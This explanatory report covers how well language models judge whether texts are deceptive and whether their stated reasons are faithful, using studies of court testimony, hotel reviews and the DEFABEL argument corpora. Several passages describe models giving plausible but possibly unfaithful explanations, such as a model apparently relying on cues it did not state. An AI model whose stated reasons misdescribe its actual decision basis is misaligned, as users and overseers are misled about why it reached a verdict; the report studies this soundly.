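# Language models as judges of deceptive text: how accurate their verdicts are and whether their stated reasons explain them

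## What it means for a text to be deceptive and for a model's reasons to be faithful

Deception detection is the attempt to judge from people's words or behavior whether they mean to mislead. Police officers, juries and the operators of review websites all have reasons to attempt it. Researchers have tried polygraphs, facial expression analysis, brain imaging and word counts, often with middling results. The newest method is to ask a large language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues and can therefore answer questions about one. A user gives it a text, such as a witness statement or a hotel review, and asks whether the author is being truthful or deceptive. The model returns a label and, on request, a paragraph of reasons.

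In this report, a judge is a model that labels a text as deceptive or not, and its verdict is that label. We ask whether the verdict is right more often than a guess would be, and whether the judge's stated reasons describe what produced the verdict. A judge can do well on either question and badly on the other, though the two are easy to confuse because a well-argued answer looks like a correct one.

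### Deception and factual error

A text is deceptive when its author intends to make readers believe something the author thinks is false, whether or not it is actually false. The traditional philosophical definition of lying is similar. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains in *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), someone who states what she believes to be false, intending her listener to believe it, is lying even if the statement turns out to be true.

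Truth and sincerity combine in four ways. An astronomer who writes that the Earth revolves around the Sun is right and sincere. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025), in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?*, imagine the same sentence from someone who believes otherwise but wants to look well informed, which makes it true but deceptive. A politician who mistakenly believes that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction, and says so, has said something false but sincere. The pupil who tells her parents she has no homework when her bag is full of it has said something false and deceptive, which is the ordinary kind of deception.

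The two sentences about the Earth are identical, so neither a person nor a machine could tell them apart from the wording alone. A judge who sees only the text has to rely on the intention to deceive affecting how people write, and whether it does is an empirical question. Checking the facts is a different task, although a model with a lot of factual knowledge may easily do that instead.

A deceptive text need not contain a lie. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she went out with him the night before. Philosophers call this a palter, a true statement that the speaker uses to create a false belief. Longer texts mix true and false statements. One example from Velutharambath and colleagues follows an accurate sentence about the Colosseum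 with the claim that the writer's family owns a secret passage into it.

Philosophers treat "deceive" as a success verb, meaning that deception occurs only if someone comes to hold a false belief. Detection researchers instead label a text as deceptive if its author was trying to deceive, whether or not it fooled any reader. That label, the ground truth, has to come from outside the text: from the author's admission, an experimenter's instructions to the author, or independent evidence.

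### A bare verdict, a chain of thought and a post-hoc explanation

Miah, Anika and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, write the judge's task as a formula. An instruction *p* and the text *t* make up the input *x*, and the model returns a label *y* = *f*(*x*), either "truthful" or "deceptive". The instruction may include a few texts with their correct labels (a few-shot prompt) or none (a zero-shot prompt).

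With the simplest instruction, the model gives only a label, which is called a bare verdict. If the model is instructed to reason step by step before deciding, the reasoning it writes is called a chain of thought. If it is instructed to give the label first and then justify it, the justification is called a post-hoc explanation.

The order of the reasoning and the verdict matters because language models produce text one small piece at a time, and each piece depends on everything before it. With a chain of thought, the model first generates the reasoning *c* from the input *x*, then generates the verdict from both *x* and *c*, so the reasoning can change the verdict. With a post-hoc explanation, the model generates the verdict from *x* alone, then generates the explanation from *x* and the verdict, so the explanation cannot have affected the verdict.

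A model's reasons can be faithful or unfaithful whether it writes them before its verdict, as a chain of thought, or afterwards, as a post-hoc explanation. A post-hoc explanation can name exactly the features that decided the verdict, while a chain of thought can be a series of sensible steps towards a label that the model would have given without them. Miah and colleagues also found no consistent gain in accuracy from asking for reasons rather than the label alone.

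### How well people do

Human accuracy at detecting lies is a low baseline for language models. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 documents in which 24,483 people, without training or equipment, judged truths and lies told by strangers. They were right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy ranged from 31% to 73% across groups of judges, but small samples explain a good part of that spread. After allowing for sampling error, Bond and DePaulo estimated the true standard deviation between studies at about 4.5 percentage points.

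Most of these judges watched and listened rather than read, but 54% is also a fair baseline for text. In experiments that compared media directly, people with a written transcript did about as well as people with sound, and better than people who saw a silent video.

People correctly recognised 61% of the truthful messages but only 47% of the lies, because they called roughly 56% of all messages truthful. The tendency to call texts truthful whether or not they are is called truth bias, and the opposite tendency is called lie bias. A judge with a truth bias so extreme that it calls everything truthful can look competent on truthful texts, but it gets every deceptive text wrong and scores 50% overall if the two kinds are equally common.

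### Separating skill from leaning

Signal detection theory, a set of methods that psychologists use for decisions under uncertainty, gives skill and leaning a number each. Take deception as the signal. The hit rate is the share of deceptive texts that the judge calls deceptive, and the false alarm rate is the share of truthful texts that the judge calls deceptive. The function *z* turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. Then:

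d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The formulas assume that each text gives the judge some amount of evidence of deception. These amounts form one bell curve for truthful texts and another, centered somewhat higher, for deceptive texts. The judge says "deceptive" whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the centers of the two curves in standard deviations, and it is 0 for a judge that cannot tell the texts apart. The value c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A positive c means that the judge needs a lot of evidence to say "deceptive", which is truth bias, and a negative c means that it needs little, which is lie bias.

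Here are two invented judges, each with 100 deceptive and 100 truthful texts to read.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (deceptive texts called deceptive) | 80 | 40 |
| False alarms (truthful texts called deceptive) | 60 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Share of texts judged truthful | 30% | 70% |
| d′ | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| c | −0.55 | +0.55 |

Judges A and B are equally accurate and equally skilled, yet A accuses 140 authors and B accuses 60. This difference matters when the proportion of deceptive texts changes. If only one text in ten were deceptive, A would be right 44% of the time and B 76%, even though their ability to tell the texts apart had not changed. An accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows that proportion, so researchers often report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on truthful texts and the accuracy on deceptive ones.

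For people, Bond and DePaulo found a very low mean d′ of 0.24. Their overall hit and false alarm rates imply a c of about 0.17, a mild truth bias. They calculated that an unbiased judge with the same d′ would score at most 54.8%, while people in the relevant samples scored 54.5%. Removing truth bias would therefore hardly improve people's scores on a balanced set. But the threshold does vary a good deal from study to study. In studies where people caught more of the lies, they also tended to misjudge more of the truths (r = −.53 between the two accuracy rates). It is therefore easy to mistake a change in a judge's threshold for a change in skill, whether the judge is a human or a machine.

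### What a judge might look for

Psychologists have proposed many cues, features of a text that one might take as signs of truth or deception. Four families of ideas turn up again and again:

- Cognitive load: lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth, so deceptive texts should be shorter and simpler.
- Reality monitoring: memories of real events carry more sights, sounds, places and times than invented ones, so truthful accounts should be richer in such detail.
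- The verifiability approach: liars avoid particulars that somebody could check, such as names and locations. As Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, point out, what counts is that a detail is checkable in principle, not that anyone has checked it.
- Criteria-based content analysis: a trained assessor goes through testimony with a checklist (logical structure, quantity of detail, spontaneous corrections, admitted gaps in memory and so on), on the assumption that people who lived through an event produce more of these features.

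All four sound reasonable, and three of them recommend detail, but the measured links between cues and deception are weak. A 2003 meta-analysis by DePaulo and colleagues covered 158 cues and found that most have little or no relation to deception. Some cues change direction with the setting. For example, studies that Velutharambath and colleagues review suggest that liars in individualistic cultures use "I" and "me" less than truth-tellers do, while liars in collectivistic cultures use them more.

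These theories also make a model's stated reasons harder to interpret. Textbooks, news articles and crime fiction repeat them often, so a model's training text almost certainly contains them. A model can therefore write fluently about missing sensory detail whether or not the missing detail affected its verdict.

### Faithful reasons and plausible ones

The decision basis of a verdict is the set of features of the prompt and the text that actually caused the verdict. It may include features users would not expect, such as the order in which the instruction lists the two labels. Faithfulness is the degree to which the stated reasoning describes the decision basis.

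Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. They worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. In their example, a human judge in a courtroom sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the program's actual reasoning, an error that gets worse the more convincing the explanation is.

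Two of their rules for evaluation apply directly to judges of deception. First, people should not grade faithfulness by reading explanations and deciding which ones seem right. Anyone who understood the model well enough to know would not need the explanation, so this method measures plausibility instead. Second, graders should not consider whether the model's prediction was correct, because an explanation of a wrong prediction can be as faithful as an explanation of a right one.

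An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers that came with highlighted content words, and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would contain no information about how the model reached its answers.

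A few sentences of English cannot reproduce a computation involving billions of numbers, so every explanation leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that faithfulness should be a matter of degree. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) raise a similar objection to experiments in which a hint in the prompt changes the answer but the reasoning does not mention it. They argue that such reasoning may only be incomplete, and that different tests of faithfulness often disagree about the same chain of thought. The objection is a serious one, and it distinguishes reasons that omit something that mattered from reasons that cite something that did not. Only the second kind makes a false statement about the decision, though both are a problem for a user who wants to know everything that influenced the verdict.

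No method directly shows what a model based its decision on, so researchers rely on indirect tests, each with its own assumptions. For this reason, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem.

### Three relations that can come apart

The amount of detail in a hotel review can matter in three separate ways. Deceptive reviews may contain less detail than truthful ones, the judge may tend to call less detailed reviews deceptive, and the judge's stated reasons may mention the lack of detail. The judge's accuracy depends on how closely the cue's effect on the verdict matches its actual relation to deception. The faithfulness of the reasons depends on how closely they match the cue's effect on the verdict. Reading the reasons alone therefore provides no evidence about accuracy or faithfulness.

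A large body of evidence covers all three for human judges. Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, gathered 153 samples of speakers and measured how strongly each of 66 cues correlated with people's judgments of deception. They compared the results with the 2003 data on real deception. A few of the correlations appear below. A positive number means that more of the cue is associated with deception, or with a judgment of deception.

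| Cue | Link to real deception | Link to people's judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of detail | −.20 | −.37 |
| Plausibility of the account | −.11 | −.47 |
| Seeming ambivalent | .19 | .49 |
| Looking away | .05 | .28 |
| Eye contact | .00 | −.15 |
| Seeming competent | −.02 | −.59 |

People mostly interpret cues to deception in the right direction, but they give them too much weight. Across the 57 cues with data on both judgments and actual deception, the average strength of the link was .25 for judgments and only .09 for deception. Still, the cues associated with deception tend to be the ones associated with judgments of deception (r = .59). Seeming incompetent is an exception. It is more strongly linked to being judged deceptive than any other cue, but it had almost no relation to lying in the three small studies that measured it.

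When surveys in 58 countries asked people how they can tell that someone is lying, the most common answer in 51 of them concerned gaze. Yet eye contact has a weaker link to people's actual judgments than most of the cues in the analysis, and looking away has a weaker link than 30 of them. Cues with a strong link to judgments, such as implausibility and ambivalence, seldom come up when people explain themselves. Hartwig and Bond use an older idea from psychology to explain this, that people have little access to how they reach such judgments and, when asked, offer a common-sense theory of what liars are like.

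Hartwig and Bond then asked where the accuracy goes. They used the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik devised for judgments that people make from uncertain cues. Under certain assumptions it splits the correlation between judgments and the truth into a product of three numbers:

.21 = .36 × .63 × .93

The .21 is human accuracy, expressed as a correlation. The .36 measures how well a set of cues, taken together, predicts real deception. The .63 measures how well cues predict people's judgments, and the .93 measures how closely the two sets of predictions agree. The smallest factor, .36, depends on how liars behave. Even a person who weighted the cues perfectly and used them with perfect consistency would reach an accuracy of only .36.

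The .93 deserves some caution because it depends on an assumption. Hartwig and Bond calculated it by dividing .21 by the other two numbers, which assumes that whatever the cues fail to predict about deception is unrelated to whatever they fail to predict about judgments. Replacing that assumption with typical values from other kinds of judgment lowers the figure to between .73 and .86, which is still high enough to support the conclusion that people fail mainly because the cues are weak.

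The evidence on self-knowledge is less direct, because most self-reports come from surveys about liars in general rather than from the same people explaining the verdicts they gave. A correlation between a cue and a judgment also does not show that the cue caused the judgment, since a speaker who gives few details may also seem incompetent. Causes are easier to test in a language model than in a person, because an experimenter can add details to a review, change nothing else, and run the model again to see whether its verdict changes.

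A verdict can be accurate or inaccurate, and the reasons given for it can be faithful or unfaithful, in any combination. Suppose a paid writer has invented a hotel review with few details and many exclamation marks. One judge calls the review deceptive and cites the missing details. The verdict is accurate because the review is invented, and the reasons are faithful because adding details reverses the verdict. A second judge gives the same answer in the same words, so a reader can't tell the two judges apart from their answers. But adding details doesn't change the second judge's verdict, while removing the exclamation marks changes it to "truthful". Its verdict on the original review is also accurate, but its reasons are unfaithful.

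A third judge calls the review truthful because the hotel exists and the street name is correct, and a wrong street name would have changed its verdict. The verdict is inaccurate but the reasons are faithful, so a user can at least see that the judge mistook factual accuracy for honesty. The last judge also calls the review truthful and cites its balanced tone, but it chose that verdict because "truthful" came first in the instruction. Here the verdict is inaccurate and the reasons are unfaithful, so a user who argued with this judge about tone would not be addressing the cause of the error.

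## Court testimony, descriptions of friends and hotel reviews: asking models for a verdict and a reason

Miah and colleagues asked three language models to judge whether court testimony, descriptions of acquaintances and hotel reviews were deceptive, sometimes asking for reasons as well as a verdict. The models were Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Google's Gemma 2 9B and OpenAI's GPT-4o. All three date from 2024 and are well behind the best models of late 2026. The study is still useful because it compares verdicts given with and without reasons on the same texts, and counts the cues mentioned in the explanations.

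### The texts and the test

The court testimony consists of 121 clips from public trials in the United States, with transcripts that average just under 80 words. Each clip's label comes from the outcome of the trial. The second set contains 320 recordings of speakers who were told to lie or tell the truth about people they liked or disliked. The third set contains 1,600 reviews of 20 Chicago hotels. Travelers posted half of them on sites such as TripAdvisor, and online workers who had never stayed at the hotels were paid to invent the other half.

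Much of the field depends on these texts. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 289 reports in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* and found that 74 used the hotel reviews and 24 used the trial clips. Markowitz and Levine drew samples from all three sets.

Miah and colleagues divided each set into four parts and tested the judges on each part in turn. The other three parts supplied the two to ten labelled texts in each few-shot prompt and the data for fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on labelled texts from the task. Miah and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Gemma, and for comparison RoBERTa, a much smaller language model from 2019. The table gives accuracy in percent. The few-shot rows show the best result among the settings tried.

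| Judge | Trial clips | Acquaintances | Hotel reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, zero-shot | 54.7 | 49.6 | 52.4 |
| Llama 3.1, few-shot | 71.7 | 57.0 | 62.9 |
| Llama 3.1, fine-tuned | 69.6 | 57.7 | 92.3 |
| Gemma 2, zero-shot | 67.8 | 52.4 | 49.3 |
| Gemma 2, few-shot | 71.7 | 55.1 | 64.8 |
| Gemma 2, fine-tuned | 75.2 | 66.6 | 90.3 |
| GPT-4o, zero-shot | 67.6 | 52.4 | 58.5 |
| GPT-4o, few-shot | 79.6 | 55.7 | 74.5 |
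| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 76.3 | 67.9 | 88.1 |

GPT-4o scored 79.6% on the trial clips, the highest of any judge that read only the transcripts. But with 121 clips the margin of error is about seven points either way, so GPT-4o did not clearly beat RoBERTa. On the descriptions of acquaintances, GPT-4o scored 55.7%, close to the 54% that people average. The 55.7% is also the best result from fifteen settings (five numbers of examples, each with three ways of choosing them), and picking the best result afterwards inflates the score. It is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o could detect these lies at all.

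Fine-tuning raised Llama's score on the hotel reviews from 52.4% to 92.3%. RoBERTa reached 88.1% with the same training data, so most of the gain seems to come from the 1,200 labelled reviews in each training set rather than from what a large model had already learned about lying. On the trial clips, with only about 90 for training, the fine-tuned Llama did slightly worse than Llama with a few examples in its prompt. Loconte and colleagues found a similar pattern across 3,653 classifiers. After they adjusted for other differences between studies, large language models, which researchers mostly used through prompts, scored about one point below simple statistical classifiers, while models of RoBERTa's type scored 3.5 points above them.

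### What happened when the models gave reasons

For the trial clips, the prompt called the model an expert judge and told it to use "linguistic cues, contextual clues, and logical consistency". One version of the prompt asked for a one-word verdict, and another for a verdict followed by a justification. In a smaller comparison without GPT-4o, the reasoning came first. These are the accuracies with randomly chosen examples in the prompt:

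| Model | Answer | Trial clips | Acquaintances | Hotel reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | Bare verdict | 68.9 | 51.7 | 59.6 |
| | Post-hoc explanation | 65.7 | 56.5 | 61.4 |
| | Chain of thought | 58.1 | 52.1 | 58.6 |
| Gemma 2 | Bare verdict | 69.6 | 54.2 | 57.7 |
| | Post-hoc explanation | 68.2 | 53.9 | 59.7 |
| | Chain of thought | 58.7 | 50.6 | 61.6 |
| GPT-4o | Bare verdict | 71.7 | 53.2 | 68.4 |
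| | Post-hoc explanation | 69.6 | 52.2 | 64.2 |

On the trial clips, all three models were less accurate when they gave a post-hoc explanation, whether or not the prompt contained examples. The losses were small, between 1.5 and 3.2 points, or two to four clips. On the other two sets, accuracy rose with explanations about as often as it fell.

Miah and colleagues suggest that the generated explanations may introduce noise. But a model generates a post-hoc explanation after its verdict, so the explanation can't affect the verdict, and these differences measure how sensitive the models are to the wording of the prompt.

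With a chain of thought, Llama and Gemma both scored about eleven points lower on the trial clips than when they gave only a verdict. Gemma scored four points higher on the reviews. Samaradiwakara, de Silva and Lobb (2026), in *Semantics of Subterfuge*, tested the same three models and four others, and also got mixed results. They scored the judges by weighted F1, which combines the share of each kind of text a judge finds with how often it is right when it uses that label. On a balanced set, a judge that gives every text the same label has a weighted F1 of about 33% and an accuracy of 50%.

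In zero-shot runs by Samaradiwakara and colleagues on the trial clips, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 42% to 72% with a chain of thought. But the test portion was a tenth of the set, about a dozen clips, so a few changed verdicts could account for the whole gain. When they repeated the test without a chain of thought on ten different portions, accuracy averaged 54%, with a standard deviation of 12.5 points between portions, so the original 42% was low by chance.

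The paper concludes that a chain of thought consistently does worse than a direct answer on the hotel reviews, but its results are less uniform. Without examples in the prompt, a chain of thought lowered GPT-4o's score from 60% to 50% but raised the scores of four of the seven models. GPT-4o mini, a smaller version, dropped from 59% to 33% with a chain of thought when its prompt contained similar examples, which is about what it would score by giving nearly every review the same label. The chain of thought may have shifted the model's threshold for calling a review deceptive more than it reduced its ability to tell the reviews apart.

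Miah and colleagues chose post-hoc explanations for the rest of their analysis, partly for accuracy and partly because they found them easier to interpret. They show two model answers to the same testimony, in which a woman says she doesn't remember something and then describes trying to call a man named Hemy. The chain of thought lists signs of deception, adds that the timeline could suggest truthfulness, and ends with "deceptive". The post-hoc explanation for the same verdict lists only signs of deception. One is that the woman gave a detailed account after saying she did not remember, although elsewhere the models treat detail as a sign of truth.

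A one-sided explanation is easier to sort into categories, but that doesn't make it more faithful. The model has already chosen a label, so any fluent defense of that label will appear to match it. If the evidence that produced the verdict was mixed, the untidy chain of thought may describe it better.

### Accuracy by cited cue

Miah and colleagues searched the explanations for certain words to find out which cues the models used. They counted the cue "detail", for example, when an explanation referred to "specific detail", and the cue "justification" when it contained "justify", "justifies" or "justification". They then calculated how often verdicts with each cue were right. The number of cases is in parentheses.

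| Texts | Model | Detail | Vagueness | Filler words | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial clips | Llama 3.1 | 86% (29) | 79% (14) | 84% (25) | 43% (23) |
| | Gemma 2 | 76% (25) | 64% (22) | 83% (12) | 100% (7) |
| | GPT-4o | 73% (26) | 80% (20) | 67% (3) | 86% (7) |
| Acquaintances | Llama 3.1 | 58% (52) | 31% (16) | 61% (28) | 69% (13) |
| | Gemma 2 | 75% (8) | 67% (9) | 50% (4) | 63% (8) |
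| | GPT-4o | 62% (21) | 100% (2) | 100% (1) | 100% (3) |
| Hotel reviews | Llama 3.1 | 65% (1,091) | 63% (117) | – | 42% (27) |
| | Gemma 2 | 69% (50) | 71% (24) | – | – |
| | GPT-4o | 59% (80) | 78% (9) | – | – |

When the models cited detail as a reason, their verdicts were right more often on the trial clips than on the reviews. Miah and colleagues infer that specific details are more informative in court, where witnesses describe events, places and actions. That may be so, but the models were more accurate on the trial clips whatever they cited. It is fairer to compare each model's accuracy when it cited detail with its overall accuracy on the same texts. On testimony, Llama was right 86% of the time when it cited detail, against about 66% overall with explanations. On reviews, GPT-4o was right 59% of the time when it cited detail, against about 64% overall, so citing detail was, if anything,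 a sign that its verdict was less likely to be right.

GPT-4o's perfect scores on descriptions of acquaintances are based on one, two and three statements. Even three correct verdicts out of three are compatible with a true accuracy of 44%. At least one of the scores based on so few examples is also in doubt. According to the paper's text, Gemma was right in six of the seven trial clips where it cited justification, but the table lists Gemma at 100% and GPT-4o at 86%, which is six out of seven.

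The counts also depend on the models' wording. Llama referred to specific detail for 1,091 of the 1,600 reviews, Gemma for 50 and GPT-4o for 80. A keyword search cannot show whether Llama relied on detail far more than the others did or may just have repeated a stock phrase. A search for "justifies" will also pick up sentences in which the model defends its own verdict.

Miah and colleagues looked more closely at 86 randomly chosen reviews in which Llama had cited specificity. It called 67 of them deceptive for lack of detail and 19 truthful because they were detailed. Set against the labels, the verdicts look like this:

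| | Called deceptive, lacking detail | Called truthful, detailed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented reviews | 54 | 7 | 61 |
| Genuine reviews | 13 | 12 | 25 |

Llama was right about 66 of the 86 reviews, or 77%. Calling every review deceptive would have been right 71% of the time, because 61 of the 86 were invented. Llama recognized 89% of the invented reviews but wrongly labeled 52% of the genuine ones deceptive. Its balanced accuracy was therefore 68%, with a d′ of about 1.15 and a c of about −0.6, a clear lie bias. Across all 1,091 reviews in which Llama cited detail, it was right 65% of the time. The gap between 77% and 65% is larger than one would expect from a random sample of this size, so these 86 reviews probably make the cue look better than it was.

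In all 86 cases, the cited cue pointed in the same direction as the verdict. This doesn't show that detail decided the verdicts, because the explanations came afterwards, and a model that had written "deceptive" for some other reason could have cited missing details just as regularly. An independent count of the details in each review would at least show whether the cited lack of detail was real.

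The other worked example is vagueness, which Llama cited for 16 of the statements about acquaintances. It labeled all 16 deceptive, although 11 of the speakers were telling the truth. One of them, complaining about a former friend, said that people had stopped spending time with him because of "that whole reason" but never explained the reason. Llama classified this as evasive. Miah and colleagues reasonably object that people talk this way when they are upset or among friends.

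The example shows how vagueness can mislead, but 16 cases are too few to show that it usually does. Half of the speakers in the whole set were truthful, so if vagueness were unrelated to lying, a group of 16 would include 11 or more truthful speakers about one time in ten. On the trial clips, Llama called 14 speakers deceptive for vagueness and was right about 11. In the hotel reviews, it mentioned vagueness 117 times but called only 92 of those reviews deceptive. Some of the other 25 explanations presumably praised a review for not being vague, and the keyword search counted those too.

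The cue table therefore measures how often a verdict is right when its explanation contains a certain word. This could help a user decide which verdicts to trust, if the figures held up on new texts. The table does not show what the model would have answered without the cue, so it cannot be used to determine whether any of the explanations were faithful.

### Court outcomes and neighboring reviews

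In the trial set, clips are labelled deceptive after a guilty verdict and truthful after an acquittal or exoneration. Loconte and colleagues class such labels as inferred rather than verified. Courts make mistakes, as exonerations show. Even a correct verdict concerns only whether someone committed a crime, and a guilty defendant can say many true things in an 80-word clip.

The labels come from verdicts, so they can also reflect jurors' assumptions about how liars behave. If jurors distrust a witness who hesitates and gives few details, that distrust can influence the verdict. A language model that relies on the same cues will then score well whether or not those cues indicate lying. GPT-4o's 79.6% is, strictly speaking, its rate of agreement with court outcomes. The same is true of scores for systems that also use sound and video, such as *DecepGPT* (2026), which reached 87.8% on these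 trials.

The trials were public and the transcripts keep some of the names, so a model may also have read about a case during training. Since some speakers appear in more than one clip, a labelled example in the prompt could come from the same person as the clip being tested. Either would raise the model's accuracy without making it better at detecting deception.

The labels on the hotel reviews are more reliable, at least for the invented half, but the genuine reviews come from a travel website, while the invented ones were written by paid workers who all had the same assignment. A classifier can therefore learn to tell the two apart by recognizing features of the assignment instead of signs of deception.

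In one few-shot setting, the prompt included the ten labelled reviews most similar in meaning to the review under test. If similarity had nothing to do with the label, about five of the ten would share the test review's label. For an invented review, about 7.1 of the ten were also invented, so a model could do fairly well by copying the majority label, without finding any sign of deception in the review itself. For the trial clips and the descriptions of acquaintances, close to five of the ten examples shared the label of the item under test.

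GPT-4o's score of 74.5% comes from this setting. It scored 68.4% with random examples and 71.9% with similar examples in equal numbers of each kind. Miah and colleagues acknowledge the problem. When they repeated the work on smartphone reviews by people who all owned the phones, the fine-tuned Llama's score fell from 92.3% to 73.4%.

Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, examined what a simple classifier using only word frequencies learns from the same hotel reviews. The classifier reached an F1 of 0.88. One of its strongest signs of deception was the word "Chicago", because people who invented a stay tended to give the full name of the hotel and the city. This habit is real, and city names also marked the invented reviews of hotels in New York, Houston and Los Angeles. But the word "Chicago" is of little use elsewhere, and the classifier's accuracy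 on the reviews from those cities was 74%.

### Newer models on the same reviews

Qu and colleagues also gave the 1,600 Chicago reviews to four models from late 2024 and 2025, without examples. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 66.9% of the time, GPT-5 mini 65.1%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 63.9% and Amazon's Nova Pro 55.1%. With 1,600 reviews, even 55% is well above chance. Qu and colleagues describe the results as no better than random guessing because the average F1 for the deceptive label was below 0.5, but it was low because the models seldom labelled a review deceptive.

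GPT-5 mini, for instance, labelled 36% of the invented reviews and about 6% of the genuine ones deceptive. This gives a d′ of about 1.2 and a c of nearly 1, which is a strong truth bias. With the same d′ and a neutral threshold, its accuracy would have been about 73%. All four models called most of the reviews truthful (between 69% and 86%), whereas Llama had favoured "deceptive" in the sample of 86.

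*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) found the same truth bias in six smaller open models, including Gemma 3 and Qwen3. The models called 83% to 92% of the reviews truthful, and their answers separated truthful from deceptive reviews poorly, with a d′ between 0.00 and 0.86. Laubrock also trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on the models' internal activations, and these reached a d′ of 2.5 to 3.0 on the same reviews. The activations therefore contained information that could distinguish the reviews, but the models used little of it in their answers.

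Laubrock then measured how the answers of four of the six models varied with 15 properties of the reviews, without asking for reasons. The final versions of all four tended to call long, detailed reviews truthful, though that cue barely correlated with the true label in this dataset (.03). They ignored the best single cue, the use of "I" and other first-person pronouns, which had a correlation of .33. These models are different from Llama 3.1, and a correlation does not prove a cause, but the result makes it more plausible that the detail Llama cited did affect its verdicts. If so, its explanations were at least partly faithful, even though the cue was a poor one.

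A test of Haiku 4.5 suggests the opposite. Qu and colleagues had the model list, from its own knowledge, what distinguishes genuine reviews from deceptive ones, and then gave it this list while it judged the reviews. Its accuracy fell from 66.9% without the list to 59.9% with it. If Haiku had already been following the list, adding it to the prompt should have made little difference. The model was apparently using something better that it did not describe when asked, although a longer prompt can also affect a model's answers for other reasons.

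## Arguments written against the author's own belief: honesty separated from factual accuracy

The genuine and invented hotel reviews came from different kinds of writers with different tasks, so a judge can tell many of them apart without detecting deception. Velutharambath and colleagues built DEFABEL, a collection of texts in which honest and dishonest writers have the same task. Everyone writes a short argument about an everyday fact, but only some believe what they argue. Because people believe many false things, the collection includes many false claims argued sincerely and many true claims argued by people who don't believe them. A judge that only checks facts should therefore do badly on it.

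### Three sets of arguments

DEFABEL has an older German corpus, a newer German corpus and an English one. Velutharambath, Wührl and Klinger made the older one in 2023 and describe it in *Can Factual Statements be Deceptive?* (2024). They picked 50 questions from TruthfulQA, whose questions people often answer with a popular misconception, and asked 151 people what they believed about each. They kept the 30 statements that people disagreed about most, such as "eating watermelon seeds causes indigestion" (false) and "camels store fat in their humps" (true). Then they asked 164 native German speakers to persuade a reader that such statements were true, whatever they themselves believed, and promised a bonus for convincing arguments.

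The writers rated their own belief on a five-point scale only after writing, so that the question would not influence their arguments. A text counted as truthful if its writer chose one of the two points on the believing side, and as deceptive otherwise. Because the midpoint counted as deceptive, some of the 643 deceptive texts may come from people who were unsure. The other 388 texts counted as truthful.

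Two of the writers argued fluently that camels store fat in their humps, which is true. One believed it and joked that humps full of water would slosh from side to side. The other did not believe it but argued that camels need reserves for long journeys and that the fat protects their organs from the heat.

Factual knowledge helps little here. Based on the published counts for the older German corpus, a judge that knew every fact and called a text truthful exactly when its statement was true would have a balanced accuracy of 54%. It would catch 66% of the deceptive texts but also call 59% of the sincere ones deceptive.

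According to the theory of cognitive dissonance, people who argue against their own view feel uncomfortable about the mismatch and may shift towards what they have just argued. If they are asked about their belief only afterwards, a text they began writing while disbelieving the statement could count as truthful. Velutharambath and colleagues therefore asked about belief both before and after the writing for the two newer corpora, which they collected between September 2024 and February 2025.

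Each participant in the newer studies saw five pairs of opposed statements and chose the statement they believed most strongly. They confirmed the choice and explained it, which should make them less likely to change their minds later. Then they wrote two arguments in random order, one for the chosen statement and one for its opposite, and rated their belief again. To raise the stakes, the instructions said that the arguments would appear in a public forum. This produced 968 German and 804 English texts, half of them deceptive. Because each participant wrote both a sincere and an insincere text on the same topic, a judge can't rely on differences between writers or topics.

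The researchers also split each corpus by topic, so that no statement in the held-out texts occurs in the training texts. Otherwise a classifier could learn which statements most authors did not believe. The held-out sets are small, with 203 texts from the older German corpus, 192 from the newer one and 150 in English. With 150 texts, the margin of error is about eight points either way.

### Weak cues and classifiers near chance

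Velutharambath, Wührl and Klinger (2024), in *How Entangled is Factuality and Deception in German?*, first looked for cues to deception in the older German corpus by measuring 128 features, including length, readability, concreteness, sentiment and the frequency of many kinds of words. None correlated significantly with deception after a correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, 13 features passed the usual significance threshold, when chance alone would produce about six, but the strongest correlation was below .10.

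Velutharambath and colleagues repeated the analysis on all three corpora, with 55 features in German and 63 in English, and again found nothing significant. They then applied it to four older English datasets. In two of them, people argued for or against their own view on controversial subjects such as abortion. Another contains people's plans for the coming week, and the last contains mostly single sentences on any subject. A positive number in the table means deceptive texts have more of the feature, and an asterisk marks a significant correlation. The authenticity score comes from LIWC, a program that counts words in psychological categories.

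| Feature | DEFABEL, English | Opinions (DecOp) | Opinions (cross-cultural) | Plans | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | .09 | −.25* | −.22* | −.11* | .02 |
| References to oneself | .03 | −.15* | −.17* | −.09* | .04 |
| Authenticity score | .05 | −.22* | −.28* | .04 | .04* |
| Negative sentiment | −.04 | .22* | .01 | −.01 | .04* |

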